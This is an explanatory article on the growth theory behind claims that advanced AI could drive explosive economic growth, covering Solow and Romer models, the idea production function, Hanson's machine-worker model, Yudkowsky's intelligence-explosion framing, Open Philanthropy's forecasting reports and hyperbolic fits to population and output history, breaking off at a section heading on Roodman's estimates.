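# Growth theory in the argument that AI could cause explosive economic growth

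## What growth theory does the argument rest on?

World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it about every 23 years. Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could raise the growth rate to 30% a year or more within this century. At 30%, output would double in less than three years. Davidson (2021) calls growth above 30% a year "explosive growth" in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

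The argument relies on growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why output rises over decades and centuries. Output here means gross world product (GWP), the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. A growth model describes how inputs such as machines, workers and technology produce output, and what makes each input grow.

### Capital in Solow's model

The usual starting point is a model that the American economist Robert Solow published in 1956. Trevor Swan, an Australian, published the essentials of the same model that year, and Dimand and Spencer (2009), in *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model*, quote Solow himself reminding fellow economists of it at a session in honour of his own paper. In a common modern form, output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings, equipment), labour L and the level of technology A:

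Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and economists often put it near one third. Each year people save a share s of output and turn it into new capital, while a share d of the old capital wears out:

(change in K) = s × Y − d × K

This is a feedback loop, since more capital yields more output and some of that output becomes more capital. But the loop weakens as capital accumulates. If α = 1/3 and labour and technology stay constant, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 26%, and doubling output takes eight times as much capital. Davidson gives the example of adding machines to a workforce of fixed size. In the end everyone has their hands full, and another machine adds very little. Meanwhile, wear and tear grows in proportion to the capital stock. At some point a year's saving only replaces what has worn out, and growth stops. A country that saves more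 ends up richer, and grows faster on its way there, but its growth eventually stops too.

If labour and technology grow, the plateau keeps moving up. In the long run, total output then grows at the growth rate of L plus the growth rate of A, and output per person grows at the rate of A alone. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by roughly 2% a year since 1900, and in Solow's model the only long-run source of that growth is technology. Statisticians usually measure technology as total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not account for. In the model, technology is exogenous, meaning that its growth is assumed rather than explained.

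Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, notes that American output per hour had risen tenfold in a hundred years and that economists of the 1950s credited almost all of the rise to technology, although later estimates gave more of the credit to capital and labour. Most of the projections to 2100 that Davidson examined still assume that technology advances at a constant rate, so their steady growth follows from that assumption.

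### Ideas as an input

Paul Romer's 1990 paper made technology part of what the growth model explains. Economists call growth endogenous when a model explains it from within, through choices such as investment and research. Romer started from a property of technology he called nonrivalry, which means that any number of places can use a design at once without anyone having to invent it again. A machine or an hour of a worker's time can be used in only one place at a time. Skills are not nonrival either, because the ability to add belongs to one person, and training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. Charles Jones (2021) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that a firm needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once.

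Romer illustrates the consequence with a firm that makes disk drives. It spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. If the firm also doubled its design work to 20,000 hours, it might produce a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make. Doubling every input, including design, would then triple the total storage produced, because the firm would ship twice as many drives, each with one and a half times the capacity.

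Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Doubling the rival inputs doubles output, and doubling the ideas as well more than doubles it. For example, in the production function above with α = 1/3, doubling capital and labour doubles output, while doubling capital, labour and technology multiplies it by about 3.2.

Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head. As a population grows, its capital is divided among more people, but all of them can use the same vaccine formula. If a firm paid for every worker, machine and design according to the value each adds, it would pay out more than it earns, so perfectly competitive markets cannot support inventors. In Romer's model, inventors hold patents, which let them charge more than the cost of production. The prospect of that profit draws people into research, and their research drives growth.

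### The idea production function

What remains is to say how fast new ideas arrive. The equation that does so is the idea production function, and most of the dispute over explosive growth concerns its exponents:

(change in A) = δ × S^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, S is research effort (the number of researchers, adjusted for skill), and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated research, since teams often pursue the same discovery. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas; if λ = 0.5, they produce only 41% more.

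The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect present ones. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004), a survey of the field, describes two opposing effects, and φ is their net result. Earlier ideas can help researchers find new ones, as when an engineer draws on a century of solved problems. This effect alone would make φ positive. Earlier ideas can also use up the easy finds, which alone would make φ negative. Jones compares this "fishing out" to a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

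Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth rate of A = δ × S^λ ÷ A^(1 − φ)

Suppose research effort S stays constant. If φ is 1, the denominator disappears and ideas grow at a constant rate forever. If φ is below 1, the denominator rises with every discovery and the growth rate falls toward zero. If φ is above 1, each discovery raises the growth rate, and in the equation A reaches infinity at a finite date. The table shows these cases for an economy whose ideas start out growing at 2% a year.

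| φ | Growth of ideas after 100 years of constant research effort | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.3% | fades towards zero |
| 0.9 | 1.7% | fades towards zero, very slowly |
| 1 | 2% | stays at 2% |
| 1.1 | 2.5% | reaches infinity after 500 years |
| 2 | no value | reaches infinity after 50 years |

The infinities mark the point at which the equation must have stopped describing the world, and nobody takes them literally. The middle rows show that steady research produces steady growth only if φ is exactly 1. Davidson calls this a knife-edge condition. In most models of this kind, a parameter has to take one precise value, and the smallest departure from it sends long-run growth to either zero or infinity. He found no reason in most of these models why the parameter should take that value. Over a single century, though, a small departure from 1 makes only a modest difference, and we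 have only about a century or two of data on modern growth.

Romer's model has φ = 1 and λ = 1. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model, in which growth comes from "creative destruction", each new product driving an older one out of the market, in effect has the same values. Romer wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and that whether opportunities in research were petering out was an empirical question that theory could not settle. He chose φ = 1 because it made the algebra convenient and because he saw no sign in recent history that the opportunities were shrinking. He added that what happens when A becomes very large hardly mattered for his question. It matters a good deal for questions about growth of 30% a year, since at that speed A becomes very large within a few decades.

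### Why Jones rejected φ = 1

In a model with φ = 1, the growth rate rises with the number of researchers, which economists call a strong scale effect. This prediction is easy to check because the number of researchers has risen greatly. Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts it.

Jones reports in his 2004 survey that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993, while the American growth rate barely changed. He counts several countries because ideas cross borders, so American growth does not depend on American researchers alone. A constant growth rate of 1.8% a year fits American income per person well from 1870 onwards, and extending the 1870–1929 trend to the end of the twentieth century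 gives a figure close to the actual level.

With φ and λ both equal to 1, the eightfold rise in research should have raised growth from 2% a year to 16%. Even if researchers duplicate much of each other's work, so that λ = 0.5, growth should still have nearly tripled. An advocate of φ = 1 would need some other force that happened to cancel the effect of the extra research almost exactly, decade after decade.

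This is much clearer evidence against φ = 1 than for any particular value. Jones granted in 2004 that it did not necessarily rule out 0.95, which would have nearly the same practical consequences as 1. By 2021 he had better measurements, which show research productivity falling in almost every field he and his colleagues examined. He put φ at about −2 for the American economy as a whole if λ is 1, and the corresponding figure for computer chips is about 0.8. The table above suggests how much the difference between these values matters.

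### Growth that needs more and more researchers

If φ is below 1, growth can still continue, provided that research effort grows. The long-run rate follows in a few lines. Write n for the growth rate of research effort S and g for the growth rate of ideas. In the equation for the growth rate of A, the numerator S^λ grows at λ × n and the denominator A^(1 − φ) grows at (1 − φ) × g. For g to stay constant, numerator and denominator must grow at the same speed, so

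g = λn / (1 − φ)

The economy also returns to this rate after a disturbance. If ideas grow faster than this, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and growth slows. If they grow more slowly, the reverse happens and growth speeds up.

If λ = 1, φ = −2.1 and research effort grows by 4% a year, then ideas grow at a rate of g = 4% ÷ 3.1, or about 1.3% a year. The 3.1 means that each 1% improvement in technology makes the next 1% require about 3.1% more research. If research effort grew by only 2% a year, ideas would grow by 0.65% a year. If research effort stopped growing, the growth rate of ideas would halve in 25 years and keep falling. In the literature on AI, the fraction λ / (1 − φ), here about 0.32, is called the "returns to research", or r.

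Jones calls this semi-endogenous growth. Research within the model produces growth, but growth lasts only as long as research effort keeps rising, and in the long run research effort can rise only as fast as the population that supplies the researchers. Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus had reached much the same conclusion in the 1960s, and Nordhaus called it a "peculiar result". A government that doubles the share of its people who work in research raises the level of technology, by about 25% in the worked example, but does not change the long-run growth rate. The temporary boost to growth can last a long time, however. Jones calculates that an economy growing at 2%, with a long-run rate of 1%, would take 14 years to fall halfway to that rate if ideas get harder to find as fast as they do in the American economy overall, and about 200 years if they get harder to find only as fast as in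 computer chips.

That slowness helps answer an obvious objection, that the population of rich countries has not grown nearly fast enough to explain their growth. Jones agrees that it has not. He estimates roughly that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s, and that population growth contributed only about 0.3 points of that. More schooling contributed 0.5 points, a rising share of people in research about 0.7, and higher employment and better use of people's talents the rest. None of these last four can rise for ever. Years of schooling are limited by the length of a life, and the share of people in research cannot exceed 100%. On this account, most of the past half-century's growth came from sources that will run out, and growth should slow as they do. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth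 in income per person, and he also concludes that growth should slow, because the United Nations projects slower population growth. So the theory he uses to argue that explosive growth is plausible predicts slowing growth as long as people do the research.

Semi-endogenous growth also has a knife-edge condition, since steady growth requires population to grow at a constant exponential rate. Jones replies that population growth can be taken as given as a historical fact, and that reproduction really is proportional to population, as when cells divide. He sees no comparable reason why new ideas should be produced in exact proportion to existing ones. His reply explains why population would naturally grow exponentially, but it does not show that the actual growth rate will stay constant, which Davidson doubts.

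Other economists fixed the 1990 model differently. Young (1995), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, proposed that a larger market leads to more kinds of product, each of which needs its own research. In his example, more types of contraceptive raise people's well-being, but improving all of them takes more research, so research effort can rise without raising the growth rate. The model keeps the equivalent of φ = 1 for each product, while the growing number of products absorbs the extra researchers. It predicts that research on a single product should not become less productive, and Jones takes his case studies of crops, chips and medicines as evidence that it does.

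Davidson considers a later model in the same family, published by Pietro Peretto in 2020. In it, new firms appear at just the rate that dilutes research enough to keep growth steady, without any parameter needing an exact value. Davidson finds it hard to accept that the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, since many real markets have become more concentrated, or that output would reach infinity in finite time if a government banned new firms. He still counts the model as a small point in favour of steady growth, because some other pressure might balance growth in a similar way.

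### Returns to accumulable inputs

Anton Korinek's *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of a draft of Davidson's report, gives a general rule that covers both Solow's capital and Romer's ideas. An input is accumulable if a rise in output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people invest part of what they produce. Korinek writes that growth depends on how output responds when all the accumulable inputs grow together. With decreasing returns, growth fades unless something outside the model sustains it. Constant returns, with a constant population, give steady exponential growth, and increasing returns give accelerating growth.

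A model with a single input shows why. Suppose output is Y = K^α, where K is capital, people reinvest a share s of output, and capital does not wear out. Capital then grows at the rate s × K^(α − 1). Each time capital doubles, this rate falls by 29% if α is 0.5, stays the same if α is 1, and rises by 41% if α is 1.5. The idea production function with constant research effort has the same algebra, with φ in place of α.

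This rule explains the behavior of the models above. Solow's model has one accumulable input, capital, with an exponent near one third, so growth fades without an outside source. Models in which output is proportional to a broad stock of capital, known as AK models, are the borderline case and grow steadily. Korinek's two examples of increasing returns are knowledge that accumulates alongside capital and knowledge that accumulates alongside population. He adds that an outside source of growth can also cause acceleration, as in an AK model with a growing population.

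In the production function at the start of this section, the exponents of capital and technology, α and 1 − α, add up to 1. Including labour's exponent raises the sum to 2 − α, which is well above 1, so it matters a great deal whether labour is accumulable. For most of history it arguably was, because more food allowed more people to survive. Since about 1880, rising incomes in the richest countries have gone with smaller families, and more output no longer leads to more workers. That leaves capital and technology as the accumulable inputs, and Davidson finds that with realistic values of φ their combined returns are too weak to make growth accelerate.

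Davidson's first draft emphasised labour. Korinek suggested asking instead which inputs matter for production, now and in the future, and which of them people can accumulate, since capital might take over work that only people can do today. Davidson rewrote the report accordingly. Korinek also thinks growth models are most useful for forecasting when they identify the condition for explosive growth, which is increasing returns to accumulable inputs. Economists can then try to find out whether the economy is moving closer to it.

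## How did growth models enter AI strategy?

If people can build machines that do human work, labour becomes an input they can accumulate. The American economist Robin Hanson built a growth model of this case in 1998, more than twenty years before Korinek advised Davidson to ask which inputs people can accumulate. Hanson was then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, with support from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity. His papers contained some of the first growth models in AI strategy, the study of how governments, companies and donors should prepare for advanced AI.

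### Hanson's machine workers

In the first week of June 1998, Hanson made two forecasts of faster growth. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), he argued that people's preference for consuming now keeps the world in a slow mode of growth, and that historical trends might carry it into a fast mode in about 150 years. Four days later, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he treated history as a series of exponential growth phases and suggested that a faster one might begin within about 50 years. He developed the second idea in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), which later researchers took up.

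That September, Hanson turned from history to theory. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, he told the Extropians list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, that growth could easily rise tenfold while wages fell as fast as computer prices (Hanson 1998). Later writers date the full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, to 1998 or 2001. He wrote it because he had found very little research on the long-run economic effects of machine intelligence.

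Hanson starts from Solow's model and adds ordinary computers, which help workers, and machine intelligences, which replace them. Machine intelligences cost too much at first, so nobody builds any, and wages rise with output per person. As computer prices fall, a machine intelligence eventually earns enough to repay its cost, and investors then build as many as the economy can employ.

In his numerical example, general technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 34.7% a year. The exponents in the production function are 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for ordinary computers and 0.5 for all other capital. Growth before machine intelligence is

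(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

Once machines can do every job, labour's exponent joins that of computers, which rises from 0.02 to 0.27:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The numerator grows because the fast-improving input now accounts for most of production. The denominator shrinks because extra output can be used to increase nearly every input to production.

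Hanson called these values conservative, but the result depends on computer prices continuing to halve every two years, whatever happens to the rest of the economy. He also assumed that people can make capital instantly and that it never wears out. Output still doubles every 27 months even if jobs that only people can do keep a small exponent of 0.05.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In this version, growth accelerates without limit once labour's exponent falls from 0.25 to 0.24, because the returns to accumulable inputs are no longer decreasing. He kept it out of his main results so that readers would not blame the dramatic conclusions on a peculiar model. To show that 45% was not absurd, he cited his historical projection, which gave about 2025 as the median date for the economy to start doubling every one to two years. He warned that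 the uncertainty was large. In 2026, world output is still growing by about 3% a year.

### Yudkowsky's returns on thinking

The machines in Hanson's model grow in number but never become smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this left out the main question. In late 2008, he and Hanson debated on a blog whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky (2013) later tried to restate the dispute in terms economists could use, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

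Yudkowsky started from a 1965 argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Yudkowsky asked what the returns on this reinvestment of intelligence would be, and compared them with a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

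Yudkowsky described three positions on AI in the same way. If returns are low, better AI soon stops yielding still better AI. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, a view he attributed to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. If k is far above 1, a single system might improve itself within days or weeks, before anybody has built a new chip factory. Yudkowsky favoured the last position, mainly because large gains in ability during human evolution had not required exponentially more time, and because inventors have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in faster or larger brains.

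One of Yudkowsky's examples comes close to the mathematics of φ above 1. In it, human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, then become programs running on those computers. The next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5 months, and speed reaches infinity after 36 months in total. Yudkowsky did not believe these figures, but used them to argue that Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips, depends on how fast the engineers work, so it cannot be extended unchanged to a world with much faster engineers.

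The report's weakness is that Yudkowsky measured none of these returns. He listed evidence, including chess programs, brain sizes and the slowdown in American TFP growth, that pointed in several directions, and proposed that others turn each position into explicit growth curves and test them against history. He wanted investigators who knew some mathematical economics, and in his announcement he said he hoped the open problems would inspire further work by economists.

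### Economists write about singularities

Academic economists were already studying the subject. In 2015 William Nordhaus, who in the 1960s had helped derive the "peculiar result" about population, examined the prospects for a "singularity", a point at which growth explodes. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones), first circulated as a draft in September 2017, took up the singularities and superintelligence that people in the machine-intelligence community were discussing. Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, who wrote it with Benjamin Jones, had built the models of ideas described in the previous section.

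The published version, Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, cites Good and credits Yudkowsky, among others, with a mathematical analysis of the case in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. It models the self-improving machine as an idea production function that covers only cognitive tasks, so that intelligence explodes if φ is above 1. It then considers the effect on the economy, which Good's argument does not. Because production also requires physical work, unlimited intelligence might raise output only modestly, unless it also made research on physical tasks much faster.

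Growth theorists thus took a scenario from the AI discussion and worked out the conditions under which it would or would not raise output. The exchange later led to a corrected proof for the paper. In his annotated copy, Jones marks a step as wrong and thanks Philip Trammell, then an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, for finding the error and supplying a correct proof. The result, that output can explode even if people do some of the tasks, still holds.

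### Why a foundation wanted economic forecasts

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made grants in areas as different as farm animal welfare, criminal justice and AI safety. Davidson writes that a working timeline for advanced AI helps the foundation choose between causes. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, foundation researcher Ajeya Cotra described transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

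Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gave transformative AI a measurable definition. According to Davidson, she used the term for AI that drives growth of gross world product to about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. She put the probability of such AI at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain as a guide, so growth theory entered through her definition, not her method.

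The definition let economists test the forecast. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense could not arrive this century if growth stayed at about 3% a year until 2100, so strong economic evidence for such growth would count against the forecast, however convincing the estimates of computation. Davidson looked for such evidence because he thought 80% was a high probability for an extraordinary claim. He found no good economic reason to dismiss the forecast.

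The definition also combined the claim that AI will be able to do nearly all human work with the claim that the economy will then grow about ten times as fast. Someone could accept Cotra's estimates of computing power but reject her 80% because they expect regulation, physical limits or slow adoption to hold growth down. Evidence of steady growth would count strongly against the second claim but only weakly against the first.

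### The reports from 2020 to 2023

In June 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fitted a curve to world output since 10,000 BCE that, if extended, reaches infinity around 2047. Roodman worked for the foundation and drew on Hanson's growth modes and a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. In September, Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020), whose main text dates from July, on the forum LessWrong to gather comments. The main early criticism came that year from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance. His *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* questioned whether the ancient data could support a claim of smooth acceleration.

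*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, October 2020) surveyed growth models for the Global Priorities Institute. It covered output growth, wages and the share of income that goes to workers. Davidson's June 2021 report combined the historical curves with growth theory.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, brought this work to a wider public in 2021 with his essay series "The Most Important Century". He argued that people alive today might see the most consequential change in human history, and used the growth reports to show that such a change was less strange than it sounds. In *A note on historical economic growth* (2021), he considered whether Hanson's separate growth modes might describe the past better than continuous acceleration, and concluded that explosive growth would remain plausible either way.

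In 2023 Davidson wrote a second report for Open Philanthropy. It extended Cotra's framework, which forecast when human-level AI would arrive, to cover how quickly AI would go from having large economic effects to reaching human level. Later that year Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch, reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth. In October Trammell and Korinek (2023) reissued their survey as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main American outlet for unpublished economics. The subject, which Hanson had announced to an email list of futurists, had now reached a working paper series for economists, although the bureau does not peer-review the papers.

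### Who reviewed whom

Much of this work came from a small circle. Open Philanthropy employed Roodman, Cotra and Davidson, so its own staff tested a forecast that mattered to its spending. Karnofsky prompted Davidson's 2021 investigation and Cotra guided it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented on Yudkowsky's 2013 report and later advised Open Philanthropy. Cotra's report grew out of discussions with him and with Dario Amodei, another adviser, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Carl Shulman, who took part in the 2008 debate and commented on Yudkowsky's report, reviewed Davidson's draft, as did Roodman, whose curve Davidson was assessing.

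But Davidson also sent drafts to people outside the circle: Garfinkel, the critic of the historical argument, Korinek, Trammell, and the growth economist Jakub Growiec. Charles Jones and Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, also commented, as did the economists Dietrich Vollrath and Paul Gaggl. The foundation published reviews alongside the report, so readers can see where the economists disagreed with him.

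### Effects on forecasts and grants

The dated documents show little sign that growth models changed Open Philanthropy's plans. Roodman wrote in June 2020 that he now understood more fully "a view that shapes the work of Open Philanthropy", which is that the range of possible futures is wide and that funders should try to lower the odds of bad ones. The foundation already held this view. Cotra said her draft did not represent the institution's view. A year later Davidson's summary repeated her 50% and 80% estimates unchanged. Neither Roodman's post nor Davidson's summary announces a new grant or a revised forecast.

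Davidson was more cautious than Cotra. He estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would drive explosive growth this century, and at least a 25% chance that growth would be so slow that by 2100 the world economy would take about 50 years to double. So his finding that economics does not rule out Cotra's forecast is much weaker than agreement with it.

Forecasters also came to rely less on the growth rate to define what they were predicting. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky called Cotra's forecast the most informative he knew. But he defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", and concentrated on systems that could automate the human work behind scientific and technological progress. Davidson's 2023 report forecast when AI could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. AI could meet either definition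 while the world economy was still growing at 3% a year.

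## Does world output follow a hyperbolic curve?

Roodman's 2020 curve for world output had a predecessor for world population. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* that fitted a curve to two thousand years of population data. The curve would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if the population kept growing in the same way. That date has now passed, and the world population is about 8.3 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*.

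### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster and his colleagues started from a difference between people and other animals. In most species a bigger population means more competition for food, so growth slows as numbers rise. People can communicate and cooperate, and the three argued that a larger human population might therefore cope better with nature than a smaller one. So they let the growth rate rise with the size of the population, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958:

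population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that population almost doubles whenever the time left until 2026.87 halves. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

The decimal 0.87 does correspond to 13 November. But in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and notes that von Foerster's paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster and his coauthors also proposed avoiding doomsday with a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the birth rate down to the death rate. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues from this proposal that von Foerster never believed in the date.

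The table compares the 1960 formula with the population figures in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 24.8 | 7.6 |

For three decades the formula underestimated world population. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s it came closer than many demographers' projections, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby titled an article in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern dates the formula's failure to about 1993, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), and Roodman's figures fall below the curve in the same year. In *Doomsday,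 Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms puts population still above the curve in 1994.

The population growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.1% a year in 1968 by Roodman's account (Cohen puts the peak in the early 1960s), and had halved by 2020. The formula implied growth of 13% a year by 2019, when the actual rate was about 1%. Population stayed above the curve for some 25 years after its growth rate peaked, because the fast growth of the 1960s had put it ahead. A long series of levels can therefore look hyperbolic for decades after the growth rate has stopped rising, which matters for output too.

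### Why the curve reaches infinity

Let y be the size of whatever is growing, population or output. The rule behind the curve is

growth rate of y = s × y^B

where s sets the scale and B measures how strongly size raises growth. The idea production function with constant research effort is the same rule, with φ = 1 + B, so a B of 0 gives steady exponential growth.

The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow y^(−B), which is 1 divided by y^B. When y grows at the rate g, y^(−B) shrinks at the rate B × g. Since g equals s × y^B, the two powers of y cancel, and y^(−B) falls by the same amount, s × B, every year:

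y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s × B × t

Here y₀ is the size at the start and t the number of years since. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero at a finite date, and if B is above 0, y^(−B) can only be zero if y is infinite. That happens after

t = 1 ÷ (B × g₀) years

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. A small B postpones the date but cannot remove it. For an economy growing at 3% a year, the date is 61 years away if B is 0.55 and about 3,300 years away if B is 0.01.

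If B is 0.55, each doubling of output takes 68% as long as the one before. Starting from 3% growth, the first doubling takes 19 years, the second 13 and the third 9, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 61 years. This is hyperbolic growth, which Roodman calls superexponential.

### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues gave only a loose reason for B to be above zero. The economist Michael Kremer gave a precise one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee.

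Kremer assumed that every person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, and that everyone else can use it. Technology therefore grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. He also assumed, following the English economist Thomas Malthus, that people turn any income above subsistence into more children, until so many people share the same land that income falls back to subsistence. Population therefore depends on how many people the current technology can feed.

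Suppose output is A × P^α, where A is technology, P is population and the amount of land is fixed. Income per person is then A ÷ P^(1 − α). If Malthusian pressure keeps income per person constant, P^(1 − α) must rise in proportion to A, so population grows 1 ÷ (1 − α) times as fast as technology. With α = 2/3, for example, 1% better technology supports 3% more people. The growth rate of technology is proportional to population, so the growth rate of population is too, which is the rule above with B = 1. The 1960 fit gave B = 1.01.

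Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. For each interval between consecutive estimates, he calculated the average growth rate and fitted it to the population at the start of the interval. Using data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error (a measure of its imprecision) of 0.11. That is far from 0 and about two standard errors above 1. The data end just before fertility began to fall around the world, so they cover a period when the Malthusian assumption roughly held.

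A single world history is weak evidence about causes, because many other things increased along with population. Kremer therefore compared regions that had developed separately. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time European ships reconnected them. Kremer found that around 1500 Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, in that order, and that the people of Flinders Island had died out.

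Five regions would fall in the predicted order by chance only once in 120 times. But the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate. A ranking also cannot show how large B is. Roodman considered fitting his own model to separate regions but decided the data were too poor. Eurasia makes up most of the world total throughout, and the record for the Americas before European contact is short and uncertain.

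### Roodman's output series

Kremer had no output figures to match his population series, so he usually assumed that income per person never changed. Roodman wanted to use output itself, because he considers it a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. He posted his technical paper to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, but the text is dated 15 June 2020 and its data end in 2019.

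Roodman calculated output by multiplying population by income per person. For population between 10,000 BCE and 1400 CE, he used a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their early figures that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Most of the later population figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who also estimated incomes for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onwards. For income in 10,000 BCE, Roodman used Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, $400 a year in 1990 prices. To fill the gaps before 1500, he assumed that income rose whenever population did. In the resulting series, world output is $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, $78 billion in the year 1, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019.

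The early part of this series mostly reflects population, which rises 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, while income per person rises 17%. Roodman's method of filling gaps also makes income fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death. He adopted another group's margins of error, which run from 100% either way in 10,000 BCE to 25% in 1700 and 1% in 2000. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of recent ones. The population estimates also agree with one another more than the evidence warrants, because scholars have often copied or adjusted earlier figures.

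To check how much this matters, Roodman lowered every figure in proportion to its uncertainty, then raised them all the same way. The median projected date for infinite output moved from 2047 to 2050 with the lower figures and to 2043 with the higher ones. This shows that a bias in one direction would change the projected date little. The check does not cover errors that vary from date to date, which could hide long pauses or sudden spurts. Garfinkel's objection to the historical argument rests largely on such weaknesses.

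### Building chance into the curve

Earlier researchers had fitted smooth curves and treated any departure from them as error. Roodman thought this misrepresented how history works. A plague that halves output one year also lowers output in later years, because growth depends on the size of the economy. The gaps between his data points also range from 5,000 years at the start to nine at the end. Kremer's method attached the same kind of random error to every interval, but if random shocks strike every five years, their combined effect over ten years is not just a larger error of the same kind.

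Roodman used stochastic calculus, a branch of mathematics for quantities that random shocks push around at every instant, and which economists use to price stock options. His model says that in each tiny interval dt, output Y changes by

(s × Y^(1 + B) + δ × Y) × dt + a random shock

The first term is the hyperbolic rule. When δ is negative, the second allows for wear and tear or loss of knowledge. The shocks grow with output. Roodman chose their exact form because it gives formulas for the probability of every possible future output, though he warned that the choice might misstate how random economic history has been. He then looked for the values of s, B, δ and the shock size that make the recorded history most probable.

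Roodman compared his method with Kremer's by simulating many histories in which B was 0.55 and estimating B from each with both methods. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, and Kremer's had one of 0.14. The simulated histories followed Roodman's own equation, so the test shows that his method is more precise if the equation is right, but it doesn't show whether the equation is right.

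He also had a second reason for bringing in chance. He hoped that it would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

### B of 0.55, and the year 2047

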